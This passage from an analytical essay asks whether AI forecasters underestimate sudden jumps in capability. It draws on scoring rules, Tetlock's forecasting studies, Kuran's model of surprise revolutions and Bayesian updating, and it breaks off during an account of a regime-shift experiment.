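# Do forecasters of AI underestimate sudden change?

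## What a sudden change is and when a forecast of it is biased

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do by some future date and what effects they will have. They usually give a probability, such as a 30% chance that some system passes a given test by the end of next year. Misjudging sudden change matters more than most of the other errors they could make, because a government with ten years' warning of a capability can prepare in ways it couldn't with six months' warning. A sudden change, also called a *discontinuity* or jump, is a single step of progress far above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the trend would have needed to reach the same level.

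Past surprises in politics and AI give some reason to suspect that forecasters give sudden changes too little weight. Kuran (1989) lists the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 as events that took the world by surprise. Neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall, and his fall surprised even the Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile. The collapse of eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 was similarly surprising. In AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament whose questions included when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which subject specialists had given an 8.6% chance and a group of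 forecasters with proven records had given 2.3%.

Forecasters who give events a 10% chance should be surprised about one time in ten, so the surprises in both records don't prove that forecasters habitually expect the present to continue. To tell whether they are surprised too often, we have to compare how often events happen with the probabilities forecasters gave them. The answer depends on who made the forecasts and how.

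### Where the numbers come from

*Domain experts* are people organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a monthly survey of such experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside a group of strong forecasters. Each member gives a number, and the organisers can take the median. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median alone improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over the individual forecasters.

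*Superforecasters* are people who were highly accurate in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) say in *Forecasting tournaments* that the project trained its volunteers against common biases, put the best of them in elite teams and combined their forecasts with an algorithm. Superforecasters' skill is real, since about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. However, the organisers picked questions whose answers they thought 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say in *False Dichotomy Alert* that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the project's methods to help less as events get rarer. Many of the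 jumps that matter in AI would have looked less than 10% likely.

Anyone who signs up can forecast in an open crowd. On Metaculus, the best-known platform of this type, the community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Individual errors tend to cancel out in such a median, but Metaculus points out that this happens only if the whole group does not share a bias. Critics of AI forecasts allege such a shared bias. Metaculus also puts great effort into *resolution criteria*, the written rules for settling a question, and compares them to a legal contract.

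In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 62 cents reads as a 62% chance. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that under a broad class of models the price is close to the traders' average belief, though that belief may be wrong. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found political prices too close to 50%. A contract at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a chance of about 83%. More than a month before the outcome, most categories showed the same bias, with favourites priced too low and longshots too high. So at long range traders tended to give unlikely outcomes too much probability, the opposite of what the stories about revolutions would suggest. However, Le had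 no category for AI, and an unlikely outcome is not necessarily a change.

### Three ways to be too low

Suppose the best AI system scored 10%, 16%, 22% and 28% on an invented benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, in four successive Decembers, a trend of six points a year. The evidence supports a 90% chance that the trend holds, which would put next December's score at 34%, and a 10% chance of a jump to 64%, a gain that would take six years at the old pace. Of the four forecasters below, three make exactly one mistake each.

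| Forecaster | Most likely score | Chance of a jump | Shortfall if the trend holds | Shortfall if the jump comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no change | 28 | 10% | 6 points | 36 points |
| Expects the trend at half speed | 31 | 10% | 3 points | 33 points |
| Gives a break too little probability | 34 | 2% | none | 30 points |
| Makes no mistake | 34 | 10% | none | 30 points |

If the jump comes, all four forecasts will be far off, and the forecaster who made no mistake will miss by as much as the one who all but ruled out the jump. If the trend holds, those two will look equally good. Errors about pace show up in any ordinary year, but the error about breaks shows up only when many forecasts are compared with many outcomes.

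*Persistence bias* means giving change a lower probability than the evidence available at the time supports. The term fits forecasters who expect no change and those who neglect breaks. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of change will also give too low a number for next December, but can correct that error by measuring the slope again. Kuran remarks that revolutions seem not at all surprising in hindsight, so a critic who judges forecasters by what is known now will find bias even in forecasts that matched the evidence available when they were made.

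### Simple rules and scores

We can compare forecasts with two mechanical rules. Here y is the latest value, r is the average yearly change and h is the number of years ahead.

- No-change forecast: y
- Trend extrapolation: y + h × r

On the invented benchmark they give 28 and 34. But whether a new score counts as a jump depends on which trend someone chose to fit. If the score is assumed to grow by a constant factor each year rather than a constant number of points, the same four December scores imply growth of about 41% a year and a next score of about 39. That score would be a small break from a straight-line trend but in line with an exponential one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a version of this mix-up, noting that on a logarithmic curve an earlier rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not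 to 12%.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither the no-change forecast nor trend extrapolation. There was weak evidence that the group medians beat the no-change forecast, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. Forecasts close to the status quo do well when little changes, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the results partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.

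For probabilities the basic standard is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 10% happen about one time in ten. Calibration is not the whole of skill, since a forecaster who repeats the long-run average for every question can be perfectly calibrated and tell nobody anything about which event is coming. Scores combine the two qualities. For N questions, with p the stated probability and x equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

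Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

Log score = (1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squares for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.) The best log score is also 0, and more negative scores are worse. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 10% gets −2.3 and one who said 0.1% gets −6.9, so the log score heavily penalizes near-zero forecasts of events that happen. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability placed on the right answer. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a die will show a six would do better on average by saying 5% than by saying the true 17%.

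### When surprise is evidence

Suppose jumps occur on 10% of questions and nothing known beforehand indicates which ones. A calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of a jump on every question, so every jump is a surprise. A critic who collects only the jumps has no evidence of bias, because testing for bias also needs the questions where nothing jumped.

Put beside this forecaster a biased one who always says 5%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the Brier score into parts, and for someone who gives the same probability q to every question, while the event happens with frequency f, the split comes down to

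Brier score = f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty and the second is the penalty for bias. The calibrated forecaster has an expected score of 0.0900 and the biased one 0.0925. Forecasting half the true probability of a jump is a serious error for anyone making plans, but it adds only 0.0025 to the expected score.

Luck can easily hide a difference that small. If the true rate is 10%, twenty independent questions will produce two jumps on average, but 39% of the time they will produce one or none, and the biased forecaster who said 5% will then get the better score. Counting jumps directly doesn't help much either. To reject the 5% figure with a false-alarm risk below 5%, a critic needs at least four jumps in twenty questions, which would happen only 13% of the time at a true rate of 10%.

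How many questions would be enough? The usual standard is a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, power being the chance of detecting the bias if it exists. The normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 149

or about 150 questions. MacKay reaches a similar order of magnitude for events near 50%: a forecaster whose probabilities are ten points off still has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true ones over 100 questions. Aldous, in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), also concludes from simulations that 100 questions are too few to show who is more accurate. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions at the time of the institute's analysis, and most of them were not about AI.

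Large biases are easier to detect. If a forecaster says 1% when the true probability is 10%, about thirty independent questions are enough to detect the bias. So we could use forecasting records to identify people who treat jumps as nearly impossible well before we could identify those who only slightly underestimate their probability.

All of this assumes independent questions, and questions about AI rarely are. One new model can lift the scores on five benchmarks in the same week. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis of a survey of 421 people, covers five benchmarks and observes that results on hard mathematics and on simple computer tasks go up and down largely with results on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. If questions come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, then n questions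 carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 150 questions shrink to 50, and a critic who wants the power of 150 needs 450. Metaculus allows for the problem by giving highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments.

Accounting for shared causes can change whether a set of forecasts looks biased. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four benchmark jumps a 10% chance, and all four happen. If the jumps are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see this only once in 10,000 times, so it is strong evidence of bias. If a single advance caused all four, they amount to one event with a 10% chance, which is weak evidence. Similarly, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that all happened. How strongly this counts against their forecasts depends mostly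 on how far the four outcomes shared a cause.

Besides counting, we can look for bias in the reasons forecasters sometimes write down, which can reveal an error that a single outcome could not. The median forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected a score of 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but the result was 82%. After reading the written rationales, Epoch AI suggested that some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend and that some had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores. Ignoring an available trend is a mistake whatever the outcome, but a wrong guess about what companies will publish has nothing to do with favouring the status quo.

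### Three views of AI forecasters

One view is that forecasters are too quick to expect the status quo to continue, so they give too little probability to change, especially sudden jumps. A second view is that AI progress has been mostly steady and forecasters misjudged its speed. In line with this view, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, praises the people with good records on AI capabilities for "taking log-linear graphs seriously". A third view is that forecasters err about equally in both directions, and their misses on AI look one-sided because people best remember the times forecasters underestimated change.

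The three explanations first differ in the errors they imply. If forecasters lean too far toward the status quo, they should underestimate change in many fields, and should still underestimate sudden breaks after they have the trend right. If they misjudge the speed of progress, most of the underestimation should disappear once they measure the trend correctly. If they err in both directions, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates. The 2022 tournament does contain some overestimates. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

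These views also lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks forecasters favor the status quo would raise the probability of a break in the trend, while someone who thinks they misjudge the speed of change would refit the curve and leave that probability unchanged. Those who think the errors run in both directions would expect that raising every forecast of change would make the forecasts less accurate.

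## How well forecasters anticipated revolutions and regime collapses

The view that forecasters lean too far toward the status quo gets much of its appeal from politics, where governments have fallen within months of confident statements that they were secure. The usual examples are Iran in 1979, eastern Europe in 1989, the Soviet Union in 1991 and the Arab uprisings of 2011. People remember these cases because they were surprises, so they don't show how often forecasters go wrong, but they are useful for studying what forecasters knew beforehand and how they used it.

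### Iran in 1979

In September 1977 the CIA concluded that Iran was an island of stability and the Shah's position very secure. Kuran writes that the demonstrations that would bring down the Shah had already begun, but the agency took them for minor disturbances that the police could handle. In August 1978 the CIA still held that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation" (quoted in Lim, *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*). The Shah left the country in January 1979.

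Others were no better at foreseeing the Shah's fall. Britain, China, Turkey and Pakistan backed him almost to the end, and the Soviet Union did so until the last few weeks. The leaders of the Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, thought the demonstrators were fanatics with no appeal to the wider public, and later lost their posts for the mistake. In December 1978 Khomeini's own lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out in April 1979.

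The CIA then produced a 186-page study of what had gone wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis, then a consultant to the agency, wrote most of it in the spring of 1979 (National Security Archive, 2019). According to the study, the analysts did not anticipate the course of events, and they neither recognised nor warned of the signs of serious trouble for the Shah that they had in the summer of 1978.

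Only the second failure counts as persistence bias. If no evidence available in 1977 pointed to a revolution, a low probability was right at the time. By the summer of 1978 it was too low. Jervis already knew the outcome when he reviewed the files. In experiments that Kuran cites, people who knew an outcome overestimated what others could have known beforehand, and training reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

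Hardly anyone warned of the Iranian revolution. A US senator, in a speech preserved as *A Few Thoughts About Iran*, recalled wondering what would happen if the Shah died or left, and writing about Iran to the secretary of state and the CIA's director in March 1978. The worry was sensible, but it was not a forecast that a popular revolt would drive the Shah out. In remarks quoted by Ray Takeyh, the director, Stansfield Turner, later said the agency had missed that a 78-year-old cleric, 15 years in exile, would unite the various forces in one national revolution. By this account, the analysts knew of the separate forces but did not foresee that they would combine.

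### Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and the Arab uprisings

The collapses of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989 were linked. According to The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall*, marches in Hungary that spring set an example, the Solidarity movement won Poland's elections that summer, and students in Prague demonstrated little more than a week after the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Protest in one country encouraged protest in the next, so the four collapses are closer to one surprise than to four. Observers also had much better grounds to expect change in Prague in October than in January. Yet Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) reports that the revolution surprised its leaders, participants and victims as well as outside observers.

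At least one Soviet insider anticipated a wider collapse. On the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Politburo heard a report from the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, about preparations for secession in the Baltic states, and did not discuss Germany. The New York Review of Books quotes Ryzhkov as saying, "I smell an overall collapse." The Soviet Union broke up two years later.

*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes two camps of Western experts on the Soviet Union. Some, usually liberals, saw Mikhail Gorbachev as an earnest reformer who could change the country and hold it together for a while. Others, usually conservatives, thought the country was immune to reform and losing its legitimacy. Each camp was partly right, since Gorbachev did reform the system and the system had lost its legitimacy. A forecaster needed to believe both things to expect a quick collapse, but liberals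 usually believed only the first and conservatives only the second.

There is less evidence for 2011. The Arab uprisings caught many intelligence agencies off guard, according to Open Briefing's *Why the United States was caught off-guard on Iran*. On 25 January 2011, the first day of mass protest in Egypt, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton publicly described the Egyptian government as stable. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later.

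None of these statements includes a probability. An analyst who calls a country "not prerevolutionary" might mean that the chance of revolution in the coming year is 1%, or that it is 10%. If the true chance is 10%, the first forecast is far too low and the second is exactly right, but a revolution would make both look wrong. We need numerical forecasts to tell whether forecasters were biased, but Kuran gives a reason to expect revolutions to surprise even unbiased forecasters.

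### How a stable regime can collapse

Kuran's theory starts from the difference between a person's *private preference*, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their *public preference*, the position they let others see. People who dislike their government often praise it in public because opposing it is dangerous, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*.

What a person shows in public depends on two things. One is how others will reward or punish the choice, and the other is the discomfort of living a lie. (The person's effect on who governs is too small to matter, so the theory leaves it out.) Let S be the share of people expected to side with the opposition, and x the strength of someone's private wish for change, from 0 to 1. That person sides with the opposition when

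R₁(S) + N(x) > R₀(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here R₁ is the reward for being in the opposition, R₀ is the reward for being on the government's side, and N is the satisfaction of acting honestly. Each reward grows with the size of its group, because a larger group gives its members more company and protection. So each person has a *threshold*, the size the opposition must reach for joining to be worthwhile. People who dislike the government more have lower thresholds.

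Take a society of ten people, A to J, with thresholds that count how many others must already be protesting.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable society | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Collapsing society | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

In the stable society, A protests alone. B and C would each join if two people were already protesting, so the protest ends with A. In the collapsing society, B's threshold has dropped from two protesters to one, perhaps because B has heard that the police won't shoot. B joins A. Two protesters are enough for C, three are enough for D, and the crowd grows one person at a time until person I joins as the ninth. J, who would need ten others, never joins.

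Average discontent doesn't explain the difference. If D through I in the stable society were so angry that each would join as soon as two others were protesting, that society would be far angrier than the one that collapsed, but it would still have only one protester. Kuran cites a historical parallel from Snyder and Tilly, who found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was not correlated with mass discontent.

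A forecaster who watches the street sees only one protester until the day society B changes. Polling would help only if it were extremely precise, because even a pollster who measured every threshold to within one person could not tell the two societies apart.

Kuran does propose a measure of how close a society is to this kind of collapse, which he calls its revolutionary potential:

(size of the shift if it comes − size of the push needed to start it) / largest possible shift

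In the stable society, a push of one extra protester would make the crowd grow by eight, from one to nine. The largest possible growth is nine, so the potential is (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regime looks secure but is close to collapse. However, the measure depends on people's thresholds, which they have good reason to hide.

The theory fits several odd features of real revolutions. Kuran argues that the revolutions in France and Iran began largely because repression eased, which lowered thresholds. The Shah had allowed the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to pre-empt pressure from President Jimmy Carter over human rights. In Russia, the regiments that usually guarded the Tsar were away at the front in early 1917, and their replacements were inexperienced recruits who sympathised with the crowds. Food queues, a factory lockout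 and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets of Petrograd on the same day, and the dynasty fell within four days. Weeks earlier, Lenin had told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see the revolution in Russia.

Cascades also have to be rare, or every unpopular government would fall. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations of many people following simple rules to test whether Kuran's model can explain both how cascades can happen and why they are rare. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, says such theories are difficult to use because one spark sputters while an identical one starts a prairie fire. The theory explains why surprises happen but gives forecasters little help in predicting them.

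### Whether anyone could have done better

Kuran concluded in *Now out of Never* that revolutions will go on surprising the world. A method that repeatedly named the countries and years in advance, with few false alarms, would refute that forecast. Kuran was somewhat more hopeful in the 1989 paper, and pointed to work at Germany's Allensbach Institute on detecting the gap between private and public opinion. But even with good measurements, announcing that a regime is close to collapse could bring on the revolution or prompt the government to act in time to prevent it.

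The sociologist Randall Collins disagreed in a 1995 exchange with Kuran, arguing that prediction is possible given the right theory and accurate data. He cited his own prediction of the Soviet Union's decline, which he had published in 1986, five years before the country dissolved. He based it on the strain that empires suffer when they hold too much territory.

Collins deserves credit for publishing his prediction and naming the right country. But he predicted decline over decades, which would have been little help to someone judging in 1988 whether the Soviet Union would survive the next five years. This is also only one correct prediction, and to judge the theory we would need to know which other states it predicted would decline. Collins could be right that theory can identify a weak state even if Kuran is right that nobody can say when it will fall.

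Kurzman raises a more radical doubt in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, using evidence from Iran. He argues that people in a revolution are mostly confused and act on their best guesses about what others will do. Those guesses can shift quickly in ways neither participants nor observers can predict. In Kuran's theory, a perfect secret poll would reveal the danger. If Kurzman is right, even such a poll taken the week before might reveal nothing, because people had not yet formed the intentions that would matter.

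### What experts expected when someone kept score

The case for a general persistence bias is much weaker in forecasts that researchers collected before anyone knew the outcomes than in famous surprises. The psychologist Philip Tetlock assembled the largest early collection, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to a 2007 review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The questions offered three possible outcomes, and forecasters divided ten points among them. Jason Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

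On average, the forecasters overestimated the probability of change. Steve LeCompte, in a review of the book, reports that experts did so more than "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for sophisticated professionals forecasting outside their own field. Experts also overestimated the chance of rare events by more than dilettantes did. The people Tetlock called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, were the least accurate because they predicted change more often than the more flexible "foxes". In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins adds that experts were less accurate than simple rules that assume the recent past will continue.

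The experts in Tetlock's study overpredicted change, which is the opposite of the mistake that the stories about Iran suggest. But two features of the questions limit what we can conclude from this. First, two of the three possible outcomes were changes, so an unsure forecaster who splits the probability about evenly gives two-thirds of it to change. If the status quo holds on half the questions, that forecaster has overpredicted change by 17 percentage points without holding any view about change. This can't be the whole explanation, because hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did, and hedgehogs preferred extreme probabilities to even splits. Second, elections and growth rates are ordinary kinds of change, and an expert could overrate the chance that a government loses seats and still underrate the chance that a crowd overthrows it.

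Tetlock's explanation is partly that people tend to set aside the *base rate*, or how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, once they can picture how a government might fall. If we know only that incumbents win 80% of the time, we should give an incumbent an 80% chance of winning. Tetlock tested the effect of imagining outcomes by having forecasters work through scenarios. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity.

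Considering scenarios one at a time can inflate a forecast. Suppose someone gives a government a 20% chance of collapse, then considers a coup, a popular revolt and a split in the ruling party, and gives each a 15% chance because it is easy to picture. If no more than one can happen, the chance of collapse has risen to 45%, though the forecaster has learned nothing new. LeCompte reports that extra detail made such errors worse. They also affected the foxes most, since open-minded people take more scenarios seriously.

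The news media reward the same mistake. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock imagines a broadcaster choosing between a guest who confidently explains why Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years and one who lists forces on both sides and says the best bet is that little will change. Experts who want airtime have a good reason to predict upheaval confidently, as the first guest does.

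### Twenty-five years of forecasts about borders and bombs

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study that covers events closer to regime collapse. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that a country's borders would change or that a region would break away. By 2022, the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

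The table compares the average forecast with how often change happened. It also shows how often forecasters gave a probability above 50% to changes that happened, and how often they did so for changes that didn't happen. Both rates are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Topic and forecasters | Average forecast minus actual frequency | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | +1 point | 74% | 2% |
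| Nuclear weapons, others | +3 points | 41% | 2% |
| Borders, specialists | −3 points | 37% | 2% |
| Borders, others | −2 points | 34% | 2% |

The forecasters slightly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and slightly underestimated changes to borders. On both topics, they comfortably beat the strategy of always predicting no change. For borders, their average Brier score was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for that strategy.

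Yet the specialists missed about two-thirds of the border changes, rating them less than 50% likely. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 37% to the border changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't. They had a fair idea of which places were at risk but could not say which of those places would change.

One result does look like too much faith in the status quo. If an event has a chance f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

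1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 10% chance of happening every five years has a 41% chance of happening at least once over 25 years. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for longer periods than this calculation implies. Someone who forecasts the next few years well can still underestimate how much will change in a generation.

The study's evidence is weakest on revolutions. The researchers chose topics on which change was uncommon but not very rare, and they had a small sample of forecasters. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Such data cannot show whether people treat a 3% risk as if it were 0.3%.

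Forecasts of nuclear war in the same study show how fragile a good record on rare events can be. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for such questions because it heavily penalizes near-zero forecasts for events that happen.

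### Statistical models and false alarms

Formal statistical models beat the human forecasters in *Expert Political Judgment* by a wide margin, so a model might have predicted the revolutions. The best-known model of political instability comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group with US government funding. The model, which the group described in 2010, used only a few variables, chiefly the type of regime. It was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that would suffer civil war or a reversal of democracy from those that would stay stable.

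That does not refute Kuran. If four of 160 countries become unstable in a given year, a model that flags 80% of the unstable countries and wrongly flags 20% of the stable ones will catch about three of the four. It will also flag about 31 of the 156 stable countries, or about ten false alarms for each hit.

When such a model flags a country, the chance of instability there rises from 2.5% to about 9%. But a government that acted on every flag would be wrong more than nine times in ten. An analyst who gave every flagged country a 9% chance would be well calibrated, but would look foolish each time one of them became unstable.

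There is no sign that political experts generally give too little probability to change, and Tetlock's large study suggests that they give it too much. They mostly can't predict when and where it will come. The case for a persistence bias is stronger in two narrower situations. Forecasters underestimate how risk accumulates over decades, and the CIA's analysts were too slow to revise their view of Iran after the evidence had shifted. The scored forecasts of the rarest upheavals are too few and too coarse to show whether forecasters underestimate their probability.

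### What might carry over to AI

Hidden information is the part of Kuran's theory with the clearest counterpart in AI. Companies test models for some time before releasing them, so outside forecasters work from out-of-date information. But in Iran nobody had the missing information, not even the Shah or Khomeini, because it was scattered among millions of people who were hiding their views from one another. An AI company can learn what its model can do by running a test. Surprises about unreleased models are therefore easier to prevent than surprises about revolutions, since it would be enough for a handful of companies to disclose their results.

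Thresholds, where a person's decision to protest depends on how many others are protesting, apply less well to AI capabilities. A model's ability to prove a theorem doesn't depend on how many other models can prove it. Cascades are more plausible in how people respond to AI. Suppose several companies would each hand important decisions to an AI system once enough competitors had done so. One company's change of mind could then set off the rest, as B's did, and surveys of current practice would give little warning.

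Forecasters may hide their own views too. A researcher who privately expects dramatic progress might give a moderate number in public to avoid ridicule, and an executive raising money might publicly predict more progress than they expect. Kuran's theory therefore gives a reason to prefer anonymous forecasts, or forecasts with money at stake, to public statements. But because it doesn't predict which distortion would be larger, it gives no general reason to think that published AI forecasts are too low.

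## The view that AI forecasters lean too hard on the status quo

Political experts show no general tendency to underrate change, so anyone who thinks AI forecasters do has to explain what is different about AI or the people who forecast it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the difference to AI itself. He calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because "the techniques which work so well in every other field" seem to fail there. His example is that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year.

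Others made the same complaint after the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote, "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the remark and has a section titled "Most People Did Not Expect This at All".

Forecasters who had only misjudged the speed of steady progress would have been surprised too. To blame the surprise on a bias toward the status quo, critics need to show how good forecasters come to have that bias. Their best argument is that these forecasters built their records on questions where little changes, start from past cases that don't resemble AI, and then revise too slowly.

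### Habits learned on geopolitics

A forecaster in a geopolitical tournament might answer a hundred questions about whether a president will resign or two countries will sign a treaty by some date. In most cases nothing happens, so people who give change a lower probability score better, and organisers who pick the top scorers will pick many such people. Forecasters are right to learn this habit in the tournament, and it becomes a mistake only if they carry it into a field where change is more common.

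In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less change than domain experts in both AI and climate technology. They gave lower probabilities to the AI advances that happened, so they were less accurate than the experts on AI, but they were more accurate on climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected less growth in carbon capture than the experts did, and actual growth was lower still. Because superforecasters expected less change on both subjects, this looks more like a habit than ignorance of AI, though the evidence comes from a handful of questions.

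### Past cases that don't resemble AI

Superforecasters usually start with a base rate from a *reference class*, the set of past cases they consider comparable. The choice of class can affect the forecast more than anything they do afterwards.

Suppose someone wants the chance that mathematicians will solve a problem next year after 150 years of failure. A common rule, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n tries as

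1 / (n + 2)

With 150 yearly tries, the rule gives 1/152, or about 0.7%. But the forecaster might count only the years in which AI systems capable of research mathematics worked on the problem. If there has been one such year, the rule gives 1/3, or about 33%. Using the lower figure means assuming that next year will be like 1950, while the higher figure is based on only one year of data.

A participant in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, an online discussion of forecasts of AI catastrophe, warns that extrapolating trends "could lead one to reject development of nuclear weapons". A forecaster who looked at the history of explosives in 1935 would have found many gradual improvements and no bomb powered by splitting atoms.

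The example shows that a low base rate can be worthless when nothing in the class resembles the event, but not that the true probability is high. No one had ever built a working cold-fusion reactor either, and forecasters who gave that a low probability were right. Another participant in the discussion asks people who worry about AI catastrophe to list the possible base rates and argue for the most relevant ones, so that both sides can dispute them one at a time.

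### How fast a forecast should move

A low starting point would do little harm if forecasters abandoned it quickly when evidence of a break arrived. Bayes' rule says how quickly they should. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI progress has shifted to a faster regime, then sees a result that is four times more likely if it has. The odds rise from 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, to 0.21, a probability of about 17%. A forecaster who starts at 1% should end at only about 4%. The table shows the effect of further results of the same strength, each independent of the others.

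| Starting probability | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |

A forecaster who says 4% after a striking result may have revised correctly, because evidence that justifies multiplying the odds by four moves a forecast from 1% to about 4%. A critic who finds 4% absurd is then objecting to the initial 1%. To show that a forecaster revised too little, the critic has to compare the forecasts from before and after the result. A forecaster who moved from 5% to 8% on the same evidence, for example, raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.65.

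In real forecasting, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio, so it is hard to prove that anyone revised a forecast too slowly. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing situations in which they know the ratio.

### An experiment on detecting shifts

Companies can miss a real shift or react to one that isn't happening. Schwinn thought mountain bikes were a fad and lost its lead in the American bicycle market. Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips because Japanese manufacturers seemed to be switching to it, but the switch never came. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives both examples and then tests what leads people to make each error.

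Massey and Wu used two urns, a red one holding mostly red balls and a blue one holding mostly blue balls. A computer started drawing from the red urn. Before each draw it might switch to the blue urn, and once it switched it never went back. The subjects knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix in the urns, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched ten draws at a time and, after each draw, estimated the chance that the switch had already happened. They earned money for accuracy.

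The same blue ball can imply very different chances of a switch. If switches have a 20% chance and the urns are 90/10, a blue ball on the first draw multiplies the odds of a switch by nine, from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a 69% chance. If switches have a 2% chance and the urns are 60/40, the same draw implies a 3% chance.

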